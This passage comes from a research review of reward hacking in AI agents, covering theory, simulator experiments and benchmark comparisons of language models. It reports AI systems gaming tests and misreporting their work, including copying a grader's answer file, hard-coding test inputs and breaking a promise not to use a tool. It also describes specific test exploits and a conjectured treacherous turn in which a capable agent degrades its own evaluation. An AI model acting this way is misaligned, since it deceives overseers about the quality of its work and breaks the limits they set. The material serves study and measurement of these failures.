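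Finally, the tool argument holds λ fixed, although training is partly meant to change it. In the table's worst case, a 46 percent loss with 100 tools, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the loss to 5 percent, about the same as with 5 tools. Wang and Huang accept that training can lower λ but expect new tools to keep creating new unmeasured qualities. Training could also raise λ if it rewards scores heavily enough. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* studies this kind of effect by comparing closely related models with and without extra reinforcement learning. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models tend to have smaller gaps between public and held-out test results, which is hard to reconcile with gaming that grows without bound.

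None of these comparisons varies only the number of tools. Wang and Huang propose testing its effect directly by giving the same model progressively larger sets of tools and checking whether the unmeasured parts of its work get worse.

### A conjectured threshold

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent's behavior doesn't change the evaluation. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade it. They call gaming a fixed evaluation the Goodhart regime, and degrading the evaluation the Campbell regime, after the social scientist Donald Campbell. In the Campbell regime, the agent's outputs are harder to assess, so the evaluation effectively covers fewer qualities. An agent can degrade the evaluation without tampering with the evaluator's code.

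Evaluation might fall behind even if the agent isn't trying to evade it. More capable agents produce longer chains of actions and more intricate reasoning, and a fixed evaluation may miss more of what matters in them. In the stronger form of this idea, the agent deliberately spends some of its effort making its work hard to check. Wang and Huang conjecture that this begins above a critical capability B\*, where extra honest work brings diminishing returns and the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation. Just above B\*, the designer could be worse off with a more capable agent, a situation they call a capability trap. They compare it to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong.

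They acknowledge that they have not proved this conjecture. Their partial argument needs the net benefit of degrading the evaluation to change steadily with capability, which they haven't verified in general. A more basic problem is that in their main model, losing coverage can only lower the agent's own objective, because a quality that drops out of the evaluation stops earning reward. An agent that maximised that objective would never spend effort degrading the evaluation, so the conjecture has to add a separate benefit from manipulation and assume that it grows with capability. Such a benefit may well exist, for example if a confused judge gives higher scores, but it doesn't follow from the model.

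Some experimental evidence supports the idea that agents switch strategy when the relative rewards change. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained small language models that had moved from gaming to honest solving and, in some cases, back again. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update made the models return to gaming sooner. With easier problems, one of the two models never returned to gaming. But honest solving earned little in these experiments because the problems were too hard or the researchers had capped its reward. More capable models would solve more problems honestly, which might delay or prevent the return to gaming.

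### When a misspecified goal becomes catastrophic

Neglecting a quality can do harm without causing disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when an imperfect objective would lead to outcomes far worse than having no useful agent at all. It studies consequentialist objectives, which score the outcome regardless of how the agent reached it. Such objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

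Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The first, V₀, is the best expected value from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, achieving nothing but doing little harm. The second, V̄, is the best expected value from an agent that understands the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. That agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, so they expect V̄ to be far below V₀. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. The definition is relative, and a threshold set close to V₀ would count some fairly ordinary failures as catastrophes.

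One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its reward increases, but so does the risk of a severe blackout. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely even to get a code change accepted.

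The first theorem gives a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain. Let r\* be the designer's true reward function and r̂ the proxy. The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy conveys about the true reward. If an agent that fully maximises r̂ is to stay above the threshold, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is a capable agent's chance of achieving an outcome it aims for, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes that chance highest. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best unrelated objective. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables whose probabilities of "yes" are the two shown. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

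The division by p accounts for contingency plans, which the designer needs because they must specify the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can reach. If only one outcome in a million is reachable, the designer needs to identify about a million safe outcomes to have a good chance that at least one is reachable. For the grid agent, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of them.

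The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, with a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching any given outcome, the KL term is 2.3 bits and the bound is about 290 megabytes, which is a feasible amount. The bound approaches billions of terabytes only if the unrelated objective almost never leads to a safe outcome. That might be true of a superintelligent agent, but the theorem doesn't prove it, so it has to be assumed.

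The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences have far more structure, so someone who learns that a blackout on Tuesday is bad can infer that one on Wednesday is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the bound can stay just as large. Their argument assumes that, in any given environment, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. This seems wrong for a broad group such as "the grid stays on", because an agent that can't produce one exact sequence of logs can probably still produce some sequence in which the lights stay on. For the whole group, p would then be close to 1, and the multiplier would almost disappear.

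### Why limited capability can help

Another theorem in the paper shows that a weak proxy can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues start with a set of default policies, all equally good as far as anyone can tell in advance. The agent then shifts probability towards policies with high proxy reward, and a penalty limits how far it can move. If P₀(π) is the starting probability of policy π and f(π) is its expected proxy reward, the new probability is proportional to

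P₀(π) × exp(s × f(π))

where s is the strength of optimisation. At s = 0 nothing changes, and as s grows the agent concentrates on whichever policy has the highest proxy reward.

They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive s give an expected value above V₀, provided that some default policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise averages out, so the first small step of optimisation favours better policies on average.

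An invented case with three policies shows how the benefit can reverse:

| Policy | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good | 49.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harmful exploit | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

The expected true value rises from 0.40 to 0.44 at s = 2, then falls to 0.37 at s = 3, −0.47 at s = 5 and almost −1 by s = 10. It falls because the agent becomes able to concentrate on a policy that was almost absent at the start, even though the proxy stays the same.

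The theorem guarantees some gain, but it doesn't specify how large the gain is or show the designer how to find the right s without knowing the true values. The usual limits, a KL penalty or early stopping, also restrict what the model can achieve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is a similar remedy, because the employer gives up some measured output to protect what it can't measure.

### How far real agents meet the assumptions

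The catastrophe theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective about outcomes. Current agents meet these conditions only in part. Much of their training rewards outcomes, such as passing tests, but they also learn by imitating human text, and this training scores the action itself rather than its outcome. Developers stop training long before the model has found the best possible policy, and usually freeze its parameters before deployment. Marklund and colleagues note that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective, though it might behave as if it were. They don't establish when such systems are safe.

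Developers also don't have to keep the objective fixed. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists static evaluation among the causes of reward hacking and describes methods that update the evaluator along with the model. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the designer about uncertain outcomes and learn preferences as it works. Their theorem doesn't cover such an agent, so it doesn't establish whether one would cause a catastrophe.

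Updating the objective still requires information from people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) notes that a model in training can get unlimited feedback from a reward model, while the reward model depends on a limited supply of human judgements, at least for difficult cases. The essay concludes that patching rewards must eventually fail if optimisation keeps growing, but that this limit may be very far away. By its account, when OpenAI models hacked an outside service in 2026, the verifier lacked obvious information. Any language-model judge given OpenAI's rules for its models could have recognised the hacking as wrong, but the training system never passed that judgement to the verifier.

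## What happens in experiments that vary capability or training?

Theory alone can't settle whether a more capable agent will game a flawed measure more, but experiments can help by keeping the measure fixed and changing one thing about the agent, such as its size or training time. Early experiments used small neural networks in simulators, and more recent ones use language models.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

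In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In one environment, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In another, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak modelled on Austin, Texas. In the other two, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes and flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

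Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a proxy reward, scored it on a separate true reward, and varied the size of its neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Some proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others substituted one quantity for another, such as average speed for commute time, or measured the right quantity in only part of the relevant area.

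| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | No fall |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
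| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Fall, but no sudden shift |

The clearest sudden fall involves a car on a ramp that has to join a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp so that nobody on the highway has to brake. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and a merge would leave all 21 cars travelling at 27. If the car stays stopped on the ramp instead, the average speed of the 21 cars is about 28.6, but that car never completes its commute. In the experiment, average speed and average commute time both rose when the agents stopped merging.

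Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally, with no sign of what the larger networks would do.

Larger networks did no harm in four of the nine cases. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward.

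The result can also depend on which kind of capability increases. Under the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly unchanged. In the COVID-19 simulator, more testing gave the agent better information about infections and had a similar but smaller effect. Stronger optimisation doesn't fully explain these last two results, because the proxy reward barely rose.

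Some of the five falls in true reward are arguably not failures. The larger COVID-19 agents imposed restrictions early, before hospitals filled up, and kept both illness and restrictions low on average. They scored worse because the true reward included the political cost of acting before the public could see a problem. The larger insulin agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger agent.

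People may not be able to observe the true reward in practice, so Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector is given a trusted policy that people have already found acceptable and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. Their simple detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

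A detector that averaged these differences over a run scored 89 percent on a task about lane changes but 55 percent on the merging task. A detector that used the range of the differences scored 88 percent on the COVID-19 task but 57 percent on the proxy that measured speed only near the merge. Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies. A basic weakness of this approach is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better.

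### Before and after reasoning training

The simulated agents gamed the same environment they trained in. Language models train on large collections of problems and then work on new tasks, so a tendency to game learned in training has to carry over to those tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to test whether it does.

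In the data-entry setting, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the script that grades the answers mainly checks their format. The model games the task if it invents the missing summary. In a sales setting, it can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. As a customer service agent, it can withhold the rating link from angry customers, and as an email assistant, it can hide a message that recommends a rival assistant. Two settings use programming problems in which one test requires a wrong answer, and the model games them if its code passes every test. The last two use multiple-choice questions that give a high score to a wrong answer or a harmful action.

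Researchers compared four pairs of models whose parameters are public. In each pair, developers had trained the later model from the earlier one using reinforcement learning on problems that included mathematics and coding. The later model gamed more often in every pair. The relative increase was 32 percent for the OLMo 3 pair and 56 to 170 percent for the DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen pairs. An increase of 170 percent would take an exploit rate from 10 percent to 27 percent. OLMo's smaller increase is unsurprising because the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two reasoning models.

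The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings, which include data entry, and 43 percent elsewhere. One possible reason is that the models may have learned similar shortcuts while training heavily on code. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that some of the earlier models made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as data entry, to game them. Suppose the earlier model gets far enough to cheat in 20 percent of attempts and the later one in 80 percent, and each cheats half the time when it can. The exploit rate would rise from 10 to 40 percent, a 300 percent increase, even though the two models are equally inclined to cheat.

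The 43 percent rise is therefore better evidence that propensity increased, since it takes little skill to pick a multiple-choice answer or hide an email. Unclear instructions may also explain some of the behavior counted as gaming. When the researchers explicitly prohibited the relevant exploit in the released models they tested, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings. They couldn't determine whether the later models learned to game from shortcuts that earned reward in training or from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

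They also varied reasoning effort. Six models gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. Reasoning gives a model time both to find an exploit and to reconsider it. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid puzzles, more effort brought one model closer to the intended behaviour.

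### Model size and the onset of hacking

Researchers who study only finished models can't see how gaming began. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) produced gaming by training models on programming problems with a faulty set of tests. A program could pass these tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the test run early, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. A complete set of tests, not used in training, provided the true score. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

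In the main run, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a pass rate of 86 percent on the faulty tests. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100, then fell to 12 percent. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall with reward models.

With the same training budget, the share of hacks at the end of training rose with model size, from 8 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as threshold-like, but three sizes aren't enough to distinguish a threshold from a steep, smooth rise. Part of the increase from 7 to 14 billion may also come from instruction tuning, which is training to follow requests. The 7-billion figures match those they give for a model without this tuning, while the main 14-billion run used a model with it.

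The smallest model seems to have lacked the ability to hack. The researchers showed each model the same set of known hacks and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The smallest model answered all three questions clearly for only 10 percent of the hacks, compared with 62 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

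These abilities also developed in order during training. The 14-billion-parameter model began to assess correctness at around step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at step 47 and to explain exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking started only at around step 164. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5 percent of the time, those with high scores on the three questions were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores. Evaluators may therefore get warning of a sudden rise in hacking, but only if they test for these abilities as well as for hacking itself. Beigi and colleagues tested this only on coding tasks with three known exploits.

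They then switched the model to the complete tests at around step 180. Its hack rate fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but its answers to the three questions hardly changed. When they brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later, the hack rate rose to 25 percent in 22 steps, a level it had taken 164 steps to reach the first time. Training on an accurate reward had removed most of the hacking but not the model's ability to hack.

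### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval and a model that pursues its users' aims will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by measuring reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by changing those beliefs.

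They start with two copies of the same model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses single quotation marks:

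Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

R₁ is the rate of a feature when the model believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and R₂ is the rate under the opposite beliefs. The logit of a rate R is ln(R/(1 − R)), which keeps differences visible when rates are close to 0 or 1. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. Choosing a style of quotation marks takes no skill, so this method isolates propensity much better than a test that a weak model might be unable to game.

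The researchers first checked the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements usually identified whom each version was trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The original model had the same leaning.

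Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. This counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb the documents better, because that should have widened every gap. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on a test of keeping promises, but mixed on two other evaluations that the researchers analysed separately.

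The promise test has higher stakes than the quotation mark test. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. A late version that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership values honesty broke the promise 87 percent of the time. A late version that had learned the reverse did so 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Δ grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

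Models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. The shift towards the grader's preferred list format, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the main finding by applying the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 also had the smallest rise of any model family in the eight-setting comparison. The o3 result comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking or which features of training are responsible.

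### Why a trait spreads during training

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its high-scoring attempts. How fast a behaviour spreads should therefore depend on how common it already is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns this into an equation borrowed from population genetics. In a simple version with two competing behaviours, each round of training changes the log-odds L of one of them by an amount proportional to

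g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, and g is its reward advantage over the other behaviour, in standard deviations. If g stays constant, a behaviour takes about three and a half times as long to grow from 1 to 10 percent of attempts as from 10 to 90 percent. Under steady training, the behaviour can therefore seem to change suddenly to someone who tests the model only occasionally.

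The Beam model's equation has one constant, which was fitted on a single training run. The model then predicted changes across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The predictions covered many kinds of behaviour that the rewards encouraged or discouraged, so the result supports the general mechanism more than any specific claim about gaming.

A rare behaviour may also never become common. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles where the right action was rare. Training compared attempts in groups, and each run learned the action either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed. With about 35 such groups, a run was as likely to learn the action as not.

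If an exploit appeared in one attempt in 1,000 and succeeded whenever it appeared, a run would need about 4,400 groups of eight attempts to reach that number. A more skilled model that found the exploit twice as often would need about half as many groups. With the same training budget, one model might therefore learn to use the exploit everywhere while a slightly weaker one never learned it. This could explain some of the jumps with model size. However, the models in these experiments had at most 85 million parameters, and the rare action was the correct one rather than an exploit.

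The variety of training tasks may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because a model can reason about what the grader checks in any task that has a grader. As the number of environments grows, the model gets less practice at any trick that works in only one of them.

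An invented example illustrates how varied training environments can favour reward-seeking. It ignores the slow start of rare behaviours. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times less common than a local trick, which works in only one environment. Each round in which the trick works multiplies its weight by 1.02, while every round multiplies the weight of reward-seeking by 1.012. With one environment, reward-seeking falls even further behind. With ten environments, each local trick gets only 100 rounds, and reward-seeking ends up about twice as common as any of them. *Physics of RL*, which studies an earlier toy model, similarly finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when its starting probability is very low.

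This argument holds only if what a model learns about graders in one environment carries over to others. It also applies to honest work, since trying to do what the task intends is useful in every environment. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders reward something other than the intended result, or where thinking about the grader is an easier way to get the same score. Varied training with accurate graders might favour honest work just as much as reward-seeking.

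### Which kind of capability matters most?

The experiments changed different parts of what people call capability, and they differ in whether they mainly measured ability or propensity.

| Study | What changed | Result | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | True reward fell in 5 of 9 cases | Ability |
| Beigi and colleagues | Model size | Hack rates of 8, 48 and 65 percent | Ability |
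| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning training | Exploit rates up 32 to 170 percent | Both |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning effort | Small rise in six models, mixed across settings | Both |
| Højmark and colleagues | Stage of training | Gap in broken promises up from 16 to 78 points | Propensity |

The evidence that training increases gaming is strongest for reinforcement learning. Gaming or reward-seeking increased with reinforcement learning in four pairs of models, in successive versions of o3 and in the deliberately flawed coding environment. The effect wasn't found in Olmo 3, so it isn't universal. The quality of the reward matters at least as much as the amount of training, because the same coding model hacked far less after only 20 steps of training on complete tests.

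The evidence on size is strong where small models train directly on a reward with a known exploit, and size seems to matter there mostly because it makes the exploit possible. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Four of the nine simulated proxies did no harm as networks grew, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the larger policy did not overoptimise faster than the smaller one. The evidence on reasoning time is the weakest, since the effects are small on average and reverse in some settings. None of these experiments gave the same model more tools or longer tasks.

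## Do newer and stronger models game their tests more often?

Comparisons of released models cover the agents that people use, but they can't isolate a cause as controlled experiments can. In one detailed comparison, gaming rose steeply over several releases and then almost disappeared in the newest models. Other studies found that stronger models gamed less, or that how a developer trained a model mattered more than its strength.

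### A steep rise and a sharp fall

Luo and colleagues used language models to judge 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark where some agents copied published fixes. The table shows the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation, meaning that the agent knowingly gamed the task.

| Model | Matched tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
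|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company only on tasks that both had passed, because two models rarely pass exactly the same tasks and some tasks are easier to game than others. Of the 49 tasks that Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both passed, both models gamed 11, Opus 4.7 alone gamed 1, and Fable 5 alone gamed 25. Of the 104 tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed, both models gamed 1, the older GPT-5.1 Codex alone gamed 1, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol alone gamed 70.

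Fable 5 probably didn't need to cheat on most of its 25 tasks, because Opus 4.7 had passed all of them without a violation. The OpenAI comparison is less clear because the judges considered another 29 of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes unearned but lacked evidence of deliberate exploitation. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol gamed all 29 of those tasks, it also gamed at least 41 that its predecessor had passed legitimately. The share of unearned passes, deliberate or not, rose from 30 to 70 percent, a much smaller jump than the rise from 2 to 68 percent for deliberate exploitation alone.

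Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while Fable 5 had one. Luo and colleagues counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt contained one, so the extra attempts probably raised Opus 4.7's rate. The increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 might have been larger if both had had the same number of attempts.

The later fall is harder to interpret because the set of passed tasks changed. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the calculation. Fable 5.1 did not pass 13 of the matched tasks that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had gamed 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate was 67 percent for Fable 5 and 11 percent for Fable 5.1, so the loss of the 13 tasks accounts for only about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

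Another way to avoid this problem is to count all the tasks that each model attempted, using the totals that Luo and colleagues give.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Passed | Violation | Otherwise unearned | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (three attempts) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
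| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

The pass rate fell from 74 percent for Fable 5 to 51 percent for Fable 5.1, but legitimate passes rose from 13 to 32. GPT-6 Astra passed 8 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but had almost three times as many legitimate passes. Someone choosing by score would have preferred the older model both times. The two earlier OpenAI models passed every task in their sample, which suggests that the sample favoured tasks they could pass. That may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lower score.

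The runs did not all give agents the same access to the network and the project history, which could explain some of both the rise and the fall. If the older or newest models had less access than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they had fewer chances to cheat.

Most of the fall came from violations that used the project history. Across all five benchmarks, these fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models could have stopped looking for answers, or someone could have removed the answers, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

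Violation rates were much lower on the other four benchmarks. OpenAI's models followed a similar pattern on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the rate rose from 1 percent for GPT-5.5 to 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Four successive Anthropic models gamed 1, 3, 1 and 2 of the 67 tasks there, too few to show a trend. On MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools, no model exceeded 4 percent. The increase to around 70 percent therefore occurred only on a benchmark that often left the answer accessible to the model.

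### Does a smaller gap mean less gaming?

Results from *SpecBench*, a benchmark from the company Weco AI, seem to contradict the rise on SWE-Bench Pro. Its 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. The agent can see and run one set of tests, which check features one at a time. A second set, hidden from the agent, checks features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test requires all three in one query.

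Weco's researchers define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

An agent that passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 percentage points. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models passed more of the held-out tests and so had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. The researchers measured strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, which is a rough guide to programming ability.

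The paper argues that a positive gap reflects gaming because the held-out tests add no new requirements. Every combination of features they test is already in the written specification, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. But a program that fails the held-out tests hasn't necessarily gamed the visible ones. An agent could honestly try to meet the specification, build each feature correctly and still make mistakes when connecting them. The visible tests would miss those mistakes, and the gap would look the same as if the agent had ignored the connections on purpose.

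If every model scores close to 100 percent on the visible tests, the gap between its visible and held-out scores is close to 100 minus its held-out score. Smaller gaps in stronger models then mostly show that these models write better programs, and are weak evidence that they are less inclined to game the tests.

Some of the failures are clearly gaming. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It produced 2,900 lines built around a table of the test inputs, so the program recognised the tests instead of translating code. Other agents built features that didn't share data with one another, which could be a shortcut or just poor design. Someone would have to read the transcripts to tell which.

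The gap is informative for a user either way, because it measures how far a successful test report overstates the program's quality. This overstatement gets worse on larger projects. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 50 points over the full range from 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on tasks with more than 25,000 lines, which means that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

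One likely reason is that the number of tests didn't grow with the programs. Short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,000 lines of code, while long tasks averaged 54 for about 46,000, so coverage fell from roughly ten tests per thousand lines to one. Wang and Huang predicted that coverage would fall as agents gained tools, and here it fell as the programs got larger. Code size is still a crude predictor, since the fitted trend explains only about a fifth of the variation. Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide easily into parts.

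Giving agents more rounds to revise their programs didn't reliably close the gap. Typical gaps stayed above zero, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An agent can use a round to fix the program's design, but it can also use it to add a patch that passes one more visible test.

### Harder work and more shortcuts

The independent researcher Kunvar Thaman built *Reward Hacking Benchmark* to test whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Its tasks include processing data, investigating logs and speeding up programs. In one task, the agent has to extract specific identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked through the task's folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them in two steps.

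Across the 13 models in Thaman's results, exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Model strength explains little of this range. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks and o3 87.9 percent, but o3's exploit rate was 11.8 percent. The correlation between success rate and exploit rate is about 0.26, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

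How developers trained the models seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 gamed 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent, with a similar difference in all four families of tasks. Thaman notes that the two models differ in their whole later training, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the increase. But the result is consistent with the before-and-after comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

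Newer models didn't always game their tests more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9 percent, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, had a rate of 0 percent. According to Thaman, reasoning training shaped the older model more. The benchmark covered 13 models, none newer than Opus 4.5, so its results can't confirm or contradict the later rise on SWE-Bench Pro.

Thaman also made a harder version of each task that offered the same shortcuts but required two to ten times as much work to complete without them. The exploit rate increased for all 13 models.

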